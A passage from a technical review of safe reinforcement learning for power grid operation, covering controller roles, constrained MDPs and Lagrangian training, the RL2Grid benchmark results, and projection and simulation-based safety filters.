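The simulator has to be accurate in the conditions where the policy could do harm. Stewart and colleagues warn that simulation errors can add up to around 10%. That hardly matters for a line that the simulator shows at 60% of its limit, but a line shown at 95% could actually be at 104.5%. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that designers can easily restrict a policy's actions, such as a generator's output, but that it is much harder to ensure the grid's next state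 will also be within limits.

Su and colleagues also compare learned policies with optimisers. An optimiser's solution satisfies the modelled constraints once it converges, and engineers can trace its errors. A trained policy may handle uncertainty better, but its safety depends on the algorithm. The review lists sensitivity to modelling errors as a weakness of optimisers. This makes the comparison too favourable to learning, because most learned grid policies are also trained in simulators and can pick up the same errors.

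When a learned policy fails, a simpler approved controller, called the fallback controller, takes over and has to work from whatever state the policy left behind. A tap changer's old rule can usually do this, but no fallback can get emergency power from a battery that the policy has emptied.

These criteria should not be averaged into a score. If there is no time to correct a catastrophic mistake and no independent safeguard against it, a large saving does not make direct control acceptable.

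### Four roles for a learned program

The risk also depends on how much control the learned program has. It can suggest actions to an operator, tune the parameters of an existing rule, choose setpoints within a fixed band, or issue commands directly.

Take a substation that supplies a long feeder, where every customer's voltage must stay between 0.95 and 1.05 p.u. On winter evenings, the voltage at the far end is up to 0.04 below the substation's. On sunny middays, rooftop solar can push it 0.04 above. A substation voltage $s$ is safe in both cases if

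$$s-0.04\ge0.95\qquad\text{and}\qquad s+0.04\le1.05$$

The safe band is therefore 0.99 to 1.01, before any margin for measurement error and tap steps.

Suppose engineers trained the program before customers installed most of the solar panels. On a hot, sunny afternoon, the program infers from the heat that air-conditioning demand is heavy and voltage at the far end is low, so it chooses a substation voltage of 1.04. But the substation is at 1.00 and the far end is already at 1.03, so the change would raise the far end to 1.07.

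| Role | What happens to the mistake | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting actions | The operator sees "raise to 1.04", checks the far-end meter and rejects it | The operator's attention |
| Tuning a rule's parameters | The program proposes 1.04 as tomorrow's target, and a simulation of a sunny midday rejects it | The test before the new value takes effect |
| Choosing setpoints within a fixed band | The control system cuts 1.04 to 1.01, and the far end reaches 1.04 | The band |
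| Issuing commands directly | The program orders six tap steps of 0.00625, and the far end reaches about 1.07 | Protection, or an operator who notices in time |

The fixed band is the only one of these limits that works without anyone detecting the mistake, but it is only as reliable as the study used to set it. If customers add more solar and the midday rise grows to 0.06, a substation voltage of 1.01 puts the far end at 1.07. The band also does not limit how often the program changes the voltage. Alternating between 0.99 and 1.01 every few minutes would wear out the tap changer, so the program also needs a limit on the number of moves.

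Tuning gives engineers time to test each change, but a bad value that passes the test stays in use until the next update. The test also has to use an up-to-date model. If the simulation left out the new solar panels too, the value of 1.04 would pass.

The most cautious role for a learned controller is to suggest actions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes decision support in which the software makes recommendations and operators decide. CISA advises utilities to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. But human approval is weak protection if operators approve out of habit, and CISA also warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to work without it.

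Stewart and colleagues suggest that a utility might move from advice to automatic control after a pilot in which, for example, 99% of recommendations proved correct. At that accuracy, a policy that decides every five minutes would still make about three wrong decisions a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of those decisions, which the accuracy rate does not measure.

### Nine functions compared

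The table shows the most control that seems reasonable to consider giving a learned controller for each function today. It assumes an ordinary utility with a working tuned rule, and a particular site may justify less.

| Function | Time per decision | Can operators undo a mistake? | Worst outcome | Most control to consider | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution voltage control | Minutes | Usually | Damaged equipment or lost supply on a feeder | Setpoints within a band | Harm is mostly local and the old rules can take over |
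| Transmission voltage control | Minutes, but seconds in a collapse | Often, if they act early | Regional blackout | Suggesting actions | Simulators may miss how plants trip |
| Topology actions for congestion | 5 to 15 minutes | Usually, unless a line cannot safely reconnect | Cascading outages | Suggesting actions | The search is hard, but checking an answer is easier |
| Generation control | 4 to 6 seconds | Usually, within minutes | Growing frequency swings | Tuning parameters | The existing formula leaves little to gain |
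| Battery dispatch | Minutes | Partly, since recharging can take hours | No stored energy in an emergency | Setpoints within a band | Limits on stored energy are easy to calculate |
| Arming of remedial action schemes | Minutes to arm, a fraction of a second to act | Only before the scheme acts | Instability across a region | Tuning parameters offline | Engineers can simulate each new setting |
| Emergency load shedding | Under a second to several seconds | Not in time | Blackout | Tuning parameters offline | No person or fallback has time to step in |
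| Service restoration | Minutes to hours | Sometimes | A second blackout, or injury to a crew | Suggesting actions | Conditions after an outage are hard to simulate |
| Pump scheduling | 15 minutes to hours | Usually, while the tanks hold water | Low pressure and contamination | Setpoints within a band | Storage gives operators time |

Su and colleagues cite several studies that apply constrained reinforcement learning to voltage and reactive power control in distribution networks. The potential gain is largest on feeders with a lot of solar, where a single fixed target suits neither midday nor evening. Existing optimisers for this task need an accurate feeder model, so a learned policy has an advantage only if it can use measured data, such as smart-meter readings, to make up for a poor model.

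Transmission voltage control uses similar equipment, but its failures are much worse. In the Iberian blackout, voltages rose too fast for operators to respond, and many plants tripped earlier than the rules allowed. An optimal power flow can already calculate voltage setpoints, so a learned controller should begin by recommending which reactors to connect and when. Choosing setpoints within a narrow band is a reasonable next step once the utility has verified the plants' actual protection settings.

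The case for a learned adviser is strongest for topology actions because there are so many of them. In a substation with two busbars and ten connected elements, operators can group the elements in 512 ways, including leaving them all together. If 20 such substations are available, changing one of them gives 10,220 options and changing two gives about 50 million. An exact optimiser may not be able to search them all in time. A learned program can produce a shortlist for the ordinary contingency analysis to check. If a full check takes four minutes, an operator with a 15-minute limit can test three candidates. The fallback is redispatch, which costs money but is familiar.

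Automatic generation control (AGC) already uses a formula to calculate the required correction from the area control error, and a separate optimisation usually selects the generators that can provide it at the lowest cost. A learned program might adjust the AGC gains when the mix of generators changes, but there is little reason for it to replace the formula.

Battery dispatch is easier to limit than most grid functions because the stored energy follows a simple equation. While the battery discharges,

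$$E_{t+1}=E_t-\frac{P\,\Delta t}{\eta}$$

where $E$ is the stored energy, $P$ the power delivered, $\Delta t$ the length of the step and $\eta$ the efficiency. If a battery holds 50 MWh and must keep 20 MWh for emergencies, then at 90% efficiency it can deliver 27 MW for one hour. A few lines of code can enforce this, and Su and colleagues describe a controller that replaces any action that would completely fill or drain the battery. Model predictive control is a strong competitor when price forecasts are good. There is also a risk that no single battery's simulator would show. If 200 batteries of 5 MW each run the same policy and respond to the same price, they can move 1,000 MW at once. Stewart and colleagues list such synchronised responses among the operational risks of AI.

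Arming tables are often coarse. A row that sets 600 MW of tripping above 1,300 MW may be excessive at 1,310 MW, where 350 MW might be enough. A program trained on many stability simulations could propose finer steps. Engineers would then simulate each step and submit the modified scheme, still a fixed table, for review.

Service restoration is difficult to simulate because heaters and air conditioners all start together when power returns, so a feeder that drew 5 MW before the outage may briefly draw much more. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Frequency and Voltage-Constrained Networked Microgrid Restoration*, Selim, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a constrained policy to restart microgrids (small grids that can run on their own) in a simulated 123-bus network. The policy sets the output of inverters. A larger restoration also involves field crews, and people may be the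 only ones who know whether someone is still working on a line.

Pump scheduling is the safest place to start. The hydraulics change slowly, the pump stations' own level switches can take over, and a calibrated simulator can reproduce a normal day well. Those conditions also suit an optimiser, so a learned policy may be safe but not worth the trouble. A learned policy is easier to justify where the network is too complicated for an optimiser to solve in time, or where pump efficiency and demand vary in ways the utility's model does not capture.

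Su and colleagues find that researchers rarely train these policies on live systems, and when they do, it is mainly in low-risk settings such as the heating and cooling of buildings. Jin's (2025) survey of safe reinforcement learning, *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, lists scaling to large grids and integration with existing infrastructure among the unsolved problems.

### The dispute over emergency control

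Protection relays and load-shedding schemes are meant to work when the rest of the control system has failed, which is the main reason to keep their logic fixed. A last-resort scheme that depended on the same model, communication links or state estimator as the learned controller above it could fail at the same time and for the same reason.

Fixed logic is also easier to test and coordinate. An engineer can check every threshold in a four-stage load-shedding relay, and power plant operators can set their plants' protection to keep them connected until the last stage has acted. A neural network that shed a different amount of load each time would make that coordination harder.

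Stewart and colleagues put autonomous protection and remediation in their highest category of consequence, citing, for example, falsified frequency data that makes a controller split the grid unnecessarily. They rate the consequence of not using AI for this function as only moderate. Both ratings are the researchers' judgements. The first assumes a cyberattack or a corrupted model, so it reflects how bad a failure could be, not how often one would occur.

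Researchers in emergency control reply that fixed settings also do harm. After a short circuit, stalled air-conditioner motors can hold the voltage down for several seconds, and undervoltage relays then disconnect customers in steps. In *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) point out that these relays act quickly but do not coordinate between substations, so they can shed more load than necessary. Two neighbouring substations might both disconnect customers when one would have been enough. In *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021) add that fixed rules cannot adapt to changing operating conditions, and report that their learned controller was faster and more effective than a traditional relay in simulation.

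Underfrequency relays can have the opposite fault and shed too little load. *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (Ali and Pandey, 2025) describes sunny days in Vermont when many feeders send surplus solar power back to the transmission grid. A relay that disconnects such a feeder removes generation. Suppose one stage trips ten feeders that its designers expected to draw 3 MW each. If three are instead exporting 4 MW each, the stage removes 21 MW of demand and 12 MW of supply, so the grid gets 9 MW of relief instead of 30 MW.

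These defects are real, but they do not show that a neural network should make the live decision. Zhang and colleagues compared their controller with a traditional relay, and *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning* (Justin and Paternain, 2024) also used conventional schemes as the baseline. Outperforming these baselines shows that adapting to conditions helps. Showing that learning is needed would also require outperforming relays with up-to-date settings.

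Ali and Pandey's own remedy uses an optimiser instead of reinforcement learning. Every hour, the optimiser recalculates the relay settings using a model of the current grid and a sudden loss of about a quarter of generation. It chooses which loads to disconnect at each stage, leaving critical customers until last. The relays then act by themselves. In one test, the model's frequency stayed within 0.02 Hz of a standard commercial simulator's, a small difference given that the stages are 0.2 Hz apart. The tests used synthetic grids, and the method needs a secure way to send new settings to the relays. But if an update failed to arrive, each relay could keep working with its previous settings.

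Speed is a further obstacle to learned shedding. The recovery standard that Vu and colleagues use requires voltages to return to 0.8 p.u. within 0.33 seconds of the fault clearing, to 0.9 within 0.5 seconds and to 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. SCADA polling is too slow for this, so a learned controller would need its own fast measurements and communication links that keep working during the emergency. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning usually cannot guarantee safety, and add a penalty that grows steeply near the voltage limits. They tested the result in simulation on a standard 39-bus network, which is much smaller than a full-sized grid and avoids the problem of unreliable motor models.

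The evidence therefore better supports keeping the relay logic fixed and updating its settings more often. A learned program could help by proposing settings for engineers to simulate. The case for live learned control would be stronger if relays with up-to-date settings still shed far too much load, and if the learned controller still outperformed them when its measurements were late or missing.

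## Writing operating limits into the learning problem

Whatever role a learned program has, its designers must specify in the training setup which limits it should respect and how strictly. The voltage example in the first section did this with a penalty of −2 for each step outside the limits. A constrained formulation removes the limits from the reward and counts violations separately.

### Costs kept apart from rewards

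A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has states, actions and rewards like any other reinforcement learning problem. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance. The constrained version adds one or more costs, which the simulator reports at every step next to the reward, and a budget $d_i$ for each. The task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

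$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

where

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_{c_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_{i,t}\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over all episodes that could occur under the policy. In the voltage example, the reward would keep only the −1 for each switching operation, and a separate cost of 1 would record each step with voltage outside 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of five simulated grid tasks, returns rewards and costs as separate outputs so that the total score cannot hide violations.

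A cost that only counts violations treats voltages of 0.949 p.u. and 0.80 p.u. as equally bad, so a cost that grows with the size of the violation is often better. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) merges several limits into one cost to avoid handling each separately. This is risky because a policy with a single budget can use all of it on whichever limit brings the most reward when violated.

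### When a penalty makes violations profitable

Suppose a line overloads for half an hour on busy evenings unless the control room redispatches generation, which costs $400 per five-minute step. The designers set the reward to minus the cost in dollars and subtract another 250 for each overloaded step. Over the six steps, redispatching scores −2,400 and allowing the overload scores −1,500. The best-scoring policy therefore lets the line overload every busy evening, and more training makes it do so more reliably.

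A $500 penalty corrects this until fuel prices rise and redispatch costs $700. A $1 million penalty makes the policy too cautious. Redispatching all day costs 288 × $400 = $115,200, so the policy would do that whenever it expected more than an 11.5% chance of a single overloaded step. Early in training, when random actions constantly overload lines, the huge penalties also obscure the small differences in cost from which the policy should learn.

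In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), engineers state the limit in physical terms, such as a maximum number of overloaded time steps per month, and the training process searches for the penalty weight that achieves it. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* notes that once this weight is fixed, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary one with a penalised reward. With a CMDP, however, engineers don't have to guess the weight, or guess it again when fuel costs change and the policy needs retraining.

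If the budget allows the policy to overload a line for eight steps a month, the best-scoring policy will use those steps when redispatch is most expensive. That is usually at peak demand, when the neighbouring lines have the least spare capacity.

### Limits on an average and limits at every step

A 30-day month has 8,640 five-minute steps. Suppose the budget allows violations in 0.1% of them, or 8.64 steps a month on average. One policy causes eight one-step violations every month. Another causes none for 99 months, then a collapse in the 100th that lasts 800 steps, almost three days. Both average eight steps a month, so both stay within the budget.

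An average limit suits harm that builds up gradually, such as the ageing of a transformer that runs slightly too hot. It does not suit blackouts. For those, Pan and colleagues define a stricter form:

$$\Pr_\pi(c_{i,t}>0)=0\quad\text{for every step } t$$

Both policies fail this test. If engineers can tolerate the eight brief violations but not the collapse, they can limit the average over the worst 1% of months, called the conditional value at risk. This average is 8 for the first policy and 800 for the second. Estimating it takes many simulated months, because if each month carries a 1% risk of collapse, a batch of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none.

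Many simulators end the episode when the grid collapses, which can loosen a limit on violations without anyone noticing. A collapse lasting 800 steps would then count as one violation, and a policy that causes one such collapse every 100 months would average 0.01 violations a month. Counting every remaining step of the month as a violation avoids this.

The discount factor $\gamma$ can also lead an engineer to set the wrong violation budget. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, whereas the undiscounted count over a month is 8,640. A limit of 8.64 violations a month therefore corresponds to a discounted budget of 0.1. Entering 8.64 as the budget would permit violations in 8.64% of steps, or about 746 a month.

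Setting the budget to zero turns a limit on average cost into a limit at every step, because costs that cannot be negative average zero only if they are all zero. But a zero budget gives the policy little to learn from. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, point out that the safety signal becomes sparse as violations become rare. They also distinguish states that are safe now from states that the policy can keep safe. For example, a water tank may be one metre above its minimum level at the start of a four-hour demand peak, with every pump already running and the level falling 0.3 metres an hour. The tank is safe now, but the policy has no more pumps to start, and the level will drop below the minimum after 3 hours and 20 minutes.

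Hao and colleagues train a second function to give earlier warning:

$$F(x)=s(x)+\gamma\,(1-s(x))\,\mathbb{E}[F(x')]$$

Here $s(x)$ measures the violation in the present state $x$, from 0 for none towards 1 for a severe one, and $x'$ is the next state. If $s$ is always exactly 0 or 1, $F$ equals $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. For the tank, with $\gamma=0.99$ and 40 steps until the violation, $F$ is 0.67. The policy can therefore learn from the danger before any violation occurs. Hao and colleagues prove that $F$ is zero exactly when the policy never breaks a limit, but only if the system and the policy are both deterministic. A grid doesn't meet that condition, because demand and equipment failures are random.

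A limit on each episode lies between the two forms. Pan and colleagues describe Sauté PPO, an algorithm that gives the policy its remaining violation budget as an input. A policy that has used 8 of its 8.64 allowed violations by the 20th of the month can become more cautious for the last ten days.

### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

The commonest way to solve a CMDP combines the reward and the cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

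$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of a violation. Training adjusts the policy to raise $L$ and the multiplier to lower it:

1. Choose a starting price, such as $\lambda=1$.
2. Run the current policy through a batch of simulated months and record the average reward and the average cost.
3. Adjust the policy to improve the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
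4. Update the price with $\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the reward and the cost settle.

With a budget of 8.64 and $\eta=0.05$, the first rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Price during the round | Average violations | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 40 | +1.57 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 20 | +0.57 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 5 | −0.18 |
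| 4 | 2.95 | 12 | +0.17 |

The constraint multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) uses such a multiplier instead of a fixed penalty for voltage violations.

The multiplier, or price per violation, may never settle. Suppose only two policies are available: a cautious one that costs $100,000 a month and causes no violations, and a bold one that costs $20,000 and causes 20. The bold policy saves $4,000 per violation, so it is the better choice only when the price is below $4,000, and the multiplier swings back and forth across that point. With a budget of eight violations a month, the optimum is to pick the bold policy at random in 40% of months, at an average cost of $68,000. A utility would hardly want to operate that way, and engineers who save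 whichever policy is current when training stops may get the bold one, which exceeds the budget.

Theory guarantees convergence only if the problem is small enough to store every state in a table and the averages are exact. Even then, the guarantee applies to the average of all the policies tried, not to the last one. The standard proofs also assume that some policy meets the limits with room to spare. With a zero budget, the cost is never below the budget, so no policy can do this and the rule in step 4 can never lower the price. When a neural network is trained on samples, no particular saved policy is guaranteed to meet the limit.

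The method also does not protect the system during training. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) reports that both conventional and safe learning methods caused large and frequent violations early in its tests. It also describes the plain multiplier method as brittle because the step size needs extensive tuning. Once engineers freeze the policy, the multiplier no longer has any effect, so the penalty does not increase if violations become more common in service.

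On a simulated 118-bus transmission grid, Pan and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, to decide which of 54 generators should run and at what output. Plain PPO cost £1.58 million a day, with an overload rate of 36% and a reserve shortfall rate of 7%. Adding multipliers eliminated the shortfalls and cut the overload rate to 6%, but raised the daily cost to £3.50 million, about a fifth more than the cost under a simple rule that starts the cheapest generators first and ignores line limits. When the researchers reduced every line's rating to 85%, the overload rate rose to 16%.

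*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active Distribution System Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports better results for controlling solar panels, batteries and vehicle charging on a simulated 123-bus network. The Lagrangian version cut the average voltage violation from 0.0011 to 0.0002 p.u. and kept voltages about as secure as an optimal power flow did, with lower line losses. However, an average of 0.0002 p.u. does not rule out a brief, large violation at a single bus.

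### Constrained policy optimisation and feedback-controlled multipliers

Joshua Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation in 2017 to keep the policy within its budget throughout training. The algorithm uses a batch of episodes to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect the reward and the cost. It then picks the change that most increases the reward while keeping the predicted cost within budget and the new policy close to the old one. If the policy is already over budget, the algorithm ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the cost fastest.

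Its guarantee is a bound on the cost after each update that starts from a policy within budget:

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest permitted difference between the old and new policies' action probabilities, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost in any state. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the second term is about 140. With these settings, even a violation at every step adds up to only 100, so the bound excludes nothing. The overshoot seen in practice is usually much smaller, but this has not been proved. The bound also assumes exact estimates, and it limits only the average cost, so the policy that collapses once in 100 months would still satisfy it.

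When the direction that improves the reward conflicts with the one that reduces risk, Hao and colleagues' method removes the part of each that opposes the other and moves in a direction between the two that remain. They prove a different guarantee, that every such update improves the reward and reduces risk if the gradients are exact and the step is small enough. They tested the method on emergency braking, not on a grid. The policy stayed within its limits from every starting state tested and came within an average of 1.05% of the best possible result.

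Feedback-controlled multipliers address the swings in the price. The plain update adds up all past excesses, so it reacts late and overshoots, much as automatic generation control would with its gain set too high. In 2020, Adam Stooke and colleagues borrowed the standard remedy from control engineering, a controller with proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$\lambda_k=\max\Big(0,\ K_P\Delta_k+K_I\sum_{j\le k}\Delta_j+K_D\max(0,\,J_{c,k}-J_{c,k-1})\Big)$$

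where $\Delta_k=J_{c,k}-d$ is the excess in round $k$. The sum is the old update. The first term responds to the present excess and the last one to a rising cost. In the four-round example, a proportional gain of 0.1 would add 3.14 to the price in round 1 and subtract 0.36 in round 3, when the policy is under budget. This often makes training steadier, but it gives no new guarantee about the finished policy, and engineers have three gains to tune instead of one step size.

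### Learning from SCADA records

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from logged data alone, so a utility with years of SCADA records might hope to avoid both a simulator and trial and error. Each record contains a state, the action that operators took, the next state, and a reward and cost that engineers calculate afterwards.

The main difficulty is estimating the value of actions that the operators did not take. The Q-learning update in the first section uses the highest estimated value among all actions available in the next state. If operators never disconnected a capacitor bank during an evening peak, the estimate for doing so is a guess. When the guess is too high, the policy adopts the action, and no new experience corrects the estimate. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to what the operators did, or lower the estimates for actions with little data. Both approaches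 limit how far the policy can improve on past operation.

Dangerous states are rare in the records because operators work to prevent them. An operator who sees a voltage of 0.96 p.u. and a rising load connects the capacitor bank, so the log has few records of what happens at 0.93 p.u. Five years of five-minute records contain 525,600 steps. If the voltage was below its limit in 0.01% of them, there are about 53 such records, perhaps from three or four separate events. The policy would have to learn about emergencies from those few events, all under the equipment and protection settings of the time.

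The records also omit much of what the operators knew. Suppose staff at a power plant call to say that it will shut down in ten minutes, and the operator connects the capacitor bank in advance, but the voltage still falls when the plant stops. The log shows the capacitor bank connecting and then the voltage dropping. After enough such cases, a learning algorithm could infer that capacitors lower the voltage.

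Checking a new policy against old records is hard too. The usual method gives more weight to periods when the operators acted as the new policy would. If the policy takes a certain action 90% of the time and operators took it 10% of the time, each matching step multiplies the weight by nine. After an hour of 12 such steps, the weight is 9¹², or about 280 billion, so a few hours determine nearly all of the result.

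Imitating the operators avoids some of these problems but needs good examples. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) argues that no good examples exist for topology actions, because operators cannot solve that problem optimally at scale either. SCADA records are more useful for calibrating a simulator and supplying realistic demand and starting conditions. The agent then trains on dangerous states in the simulator, where any errors in the simulation can affect what it learns.

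### RL2Grid

RL2Grid, a benchmark released in 2025 and designed with power system operators, is the most direct test of constrained learning on transmission grids. It runs on Grid2Op, the simulation software of the French transmission operator RTE, and uses grids with 14, 36 and 118 substations. Each episode covers about a month in five-minute steps. Some versions add maintenance outages, batteries or an "opponent" that disconnects lines without warning.

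The benchmark has 32 topology tasks, in which the policy switches lines and reconnects equipment inside substations, and seven tasks in which it adjusts generators and batteries. The easiest topology tasks have 50 actions and the hardest more than 70,000. The reward combines survival, spare capacity on the lines and operating cost. The main score is the survival rate, the share of the episode that passes before the grid fails.

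Two rules imitate what operators do. The idle rule keeps the learned policy inactive while every line is below 95% of its limit. The recovery rule uses those periods to return the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time.

Each topology task also comes in two constrained versions:

- **Load shedding and islanding.** A step costs 1 if generation falls short of demand, plus 1 if part of the grid has become disconnected. The budget is zero.
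- **Line overloads.** A step costs 1 for each overloaded line and 1 for each line that the simulator has disconnected after a prolonged overload. The total for the episode must stay below a fixed threshold.

The table shows survival rates on the easiest topology tasks, without constraints. The last column gives the best result from two other common algorithms, deep Q-learning and soft actor-critic, with or without the rules.

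| Grid | PPO alone | PPO with idle rule | PPO with recovery rule | Best of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 36-bus, with maintenance and opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 118-bus, with maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 118-bus, with maintenance, opponent and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Adding a one-sentence rule raised PPO's score from 0.74 to 0.99 on the smallest grid. No method reached 0.30 on the larger grids, so the grid typically failed within about nine days. A 48-hour computing limit per run may have lowered some scores, particularly for the versions with rules, which completed fewer training steps.

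RL2Grid tested the constrained versions only on the 14-bus grid, using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. This method controlled the grid poorly, often exceeded its budgets, and produced worse overloads than policies trained without constraints. RL2Grid suggests that the constrained problem may be harder to optimise.

The design of the constraints may have contributed. An episode ends as soon as the grid sheds load or splits, so the first violation is recorded only at the moment of failure and gives no warning beyond what the survival reward already provides. Because the constraint allows no violations, the basic update can also raise the penalty weight but never lower it. A policy still learning to run the grid then faces a growing penalty for failures it cannot yet prevent.

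### Results since RL2Grid

The follow-up benchmark by Marchesini and colleagues divides each grid among several learned agents, as real grids are divided among control areas. On two years of test data for the 14-bus grid, a multi-agent version of PPO without constraints survived 79% of the time, compared with 18% for taking no action. With multipliers, it survived 19% of the time under the load-shedding constraint and 4% under the overload constraint.

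Marchesini and colleagues describe the Lagrangian agents' compliance with the limits as promising. But an agent that survives 4% of an 8,064-step episode has only about 320 steps to use up an overload budget of 50. Because an agent can easily stay under a cumulative limit by failing early, a compliance figure means little unless it is reported with the survival rate.

Generator control has worked better than topology control. On the follow-up's 118-bus grid, a single PPO agent that adjusted generators and batteries under the idle rule survived 67% of the time, compared with 29% for doing nothing. The agent had no separate cost constraint.

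A strong topology result on the 14-bus grid also came without one. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) used a search method inspired by AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. When a line reaches 98% of its limit, the method simulates up to 250 continuations before it acts. It survived 98.43% of the 8,064 steps on average, against 91.80% for a heavily tuned PPO agent. A plain reward for survival worked better than rewards that combined several goals. The method looks ahead with the same simulator that scores it, so the result does not show how well it would cope with an inaccurate grid model.

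For the larger grids, *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports longer survival and fewer violations than several rival methods. Its method converts the voltage and line limits into an average safety cost, and a language model proposes better alternatives to poor actions during training. The test episodes last 864 steps, or three days, so surviving a whole episode corresponds to a survival rate of only 0.11 in a month-long one.

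It is also unclear whether the constraint contributed to the improvement. The published penalty applies only when the predicted safety cost exceeds 1, but the network that predicts this cost outputs only values below 1. If the code matches the description, the penalty is always zero, and the improvement must come from other parts of the method, such as the language model's corrections.

None of these results shows a Lagrangian method keeping a large transmission grid within its limits for a month. The successes came from operators' rules, looking ahead with a simulator, or tasks with smoother actions. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, draws a similar conclusion and favours a safety filter that simulates each proposed action before the grid carries it out.

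## Enforcing limits while the controller runs

A safety filter sits between the policy and the equipment and checks each proposed action before SCADA sends it. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of safe control as meeting a hard limit at every step. But the five algorithms it lists as most prominent in smart grids, including Lagrangian training, all limit an average, so a policy trained with any of them still needs something to check each command.

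### Projection onto the allowed set

For continuous commands, such as an inverter's reactive power, the filter can replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. This is called projection:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\|a-\tilde a\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_{\min}\le v+Sa\le v_{\max}$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the change the policy outputs, $v$ is the vector of present voltages, and $S$ is the sensitivity, or the voltage change per unit of action. If $\tilde a$ meets the limits, the filter passes it unchanged. The method assumes that $S$ is accurate, that voltage responds linearly over the range of the action, and that nothing else changes the voltage before the next check.

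Suppose a solar farm's bus is at 1.030 p.u. and the limit is 1.050. The policy asks for 6 Mvar more reactive power to support customers further along the feeder. With an assumed effect of 0.005 p.u. per Mvar, the voltage would reach 1.060, so the filter cuts the command to

$$\frac{1.050-1.030}{0.005}=4\text{ Mvar}$$

If the true effect is 0.0065, the voltage rises by 0.026 to 1.056, and the filter has let the bus exceed its limit despite calculating correctly.

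The remedy is to use the largest plausible effect in the calculation. If engineers believe the effect lies between 0.005 and 0.0065, the safe command is 0.020/0.0065, or 3.07 Mvar rounded down. On days when the effect is really 0.005, this command raises the bus only to 1.0454 and withholds about 0.9 Mvar, or 23% of what the grid could have taken. Much of that loss can be temporary, because at the next step the filter measures 1.0454 instead of 1.050 and can allow another 0.7 Mvar.

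In Su and colleagues' table of voltage-control studies, projections and similar safety layers are the most common way to impose a limit at every step. *SAVER* (2021) projects a trained policy's commands onto a set of safe voltages for the whole feeder. The paper notes that an earlier projection method worked only when a single bus reached its limit.

Projection requires the controller to solve a small optimisation problem at every step. Tabas (2024), in *Data-Driven Constrained Control for Power Systems*, avoids this by rescaling the network's output so that it can only produce safe actions. The network outputs a number $z$ between −1 and 1, and a formula stretches that range to fit the current safe set. If the safe range is −10 to 3.1 Mvar, an output of 0.5 becomes 1.55 Mvar and an output of −0.5 becomes −5 Mvar. With several devices, the formula is

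$$a=\frac{\|z\|_\infty}{\gamma(z)}\,z$$

where $\|z\|_\infty$ is the largest entry of $z$ in absolute value and $\gamma(z)$ is the factor by which the safe set must grow or shrink for $z$ to lie on its edge. The formula needs a safe set with zero in its interior, so Tabas first shifts the set by a command already known to be safe. The policy can also train through the formula, because a small change in $z$ nearly always causes a small, calculable change in the action.

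### Simulating an action first

Nobody can disconnect 60% of a line, so projection doesn't suit switching. A filter for topology actions simulates the proposal instead:

1. Copy the latest state estimate into a power flow model.
2. Apply the proposed action, along with the forecast demand and generation for the next step.
3. Solve the power flow and find the highest line loading.
4. Pass the action if every predicted loading $\hat\rho_\ell$ satisfies $\hat\rho_\ell\le\rho_{\max}$.
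5. Otherwise, try another action from a prepared list, or do nothing.

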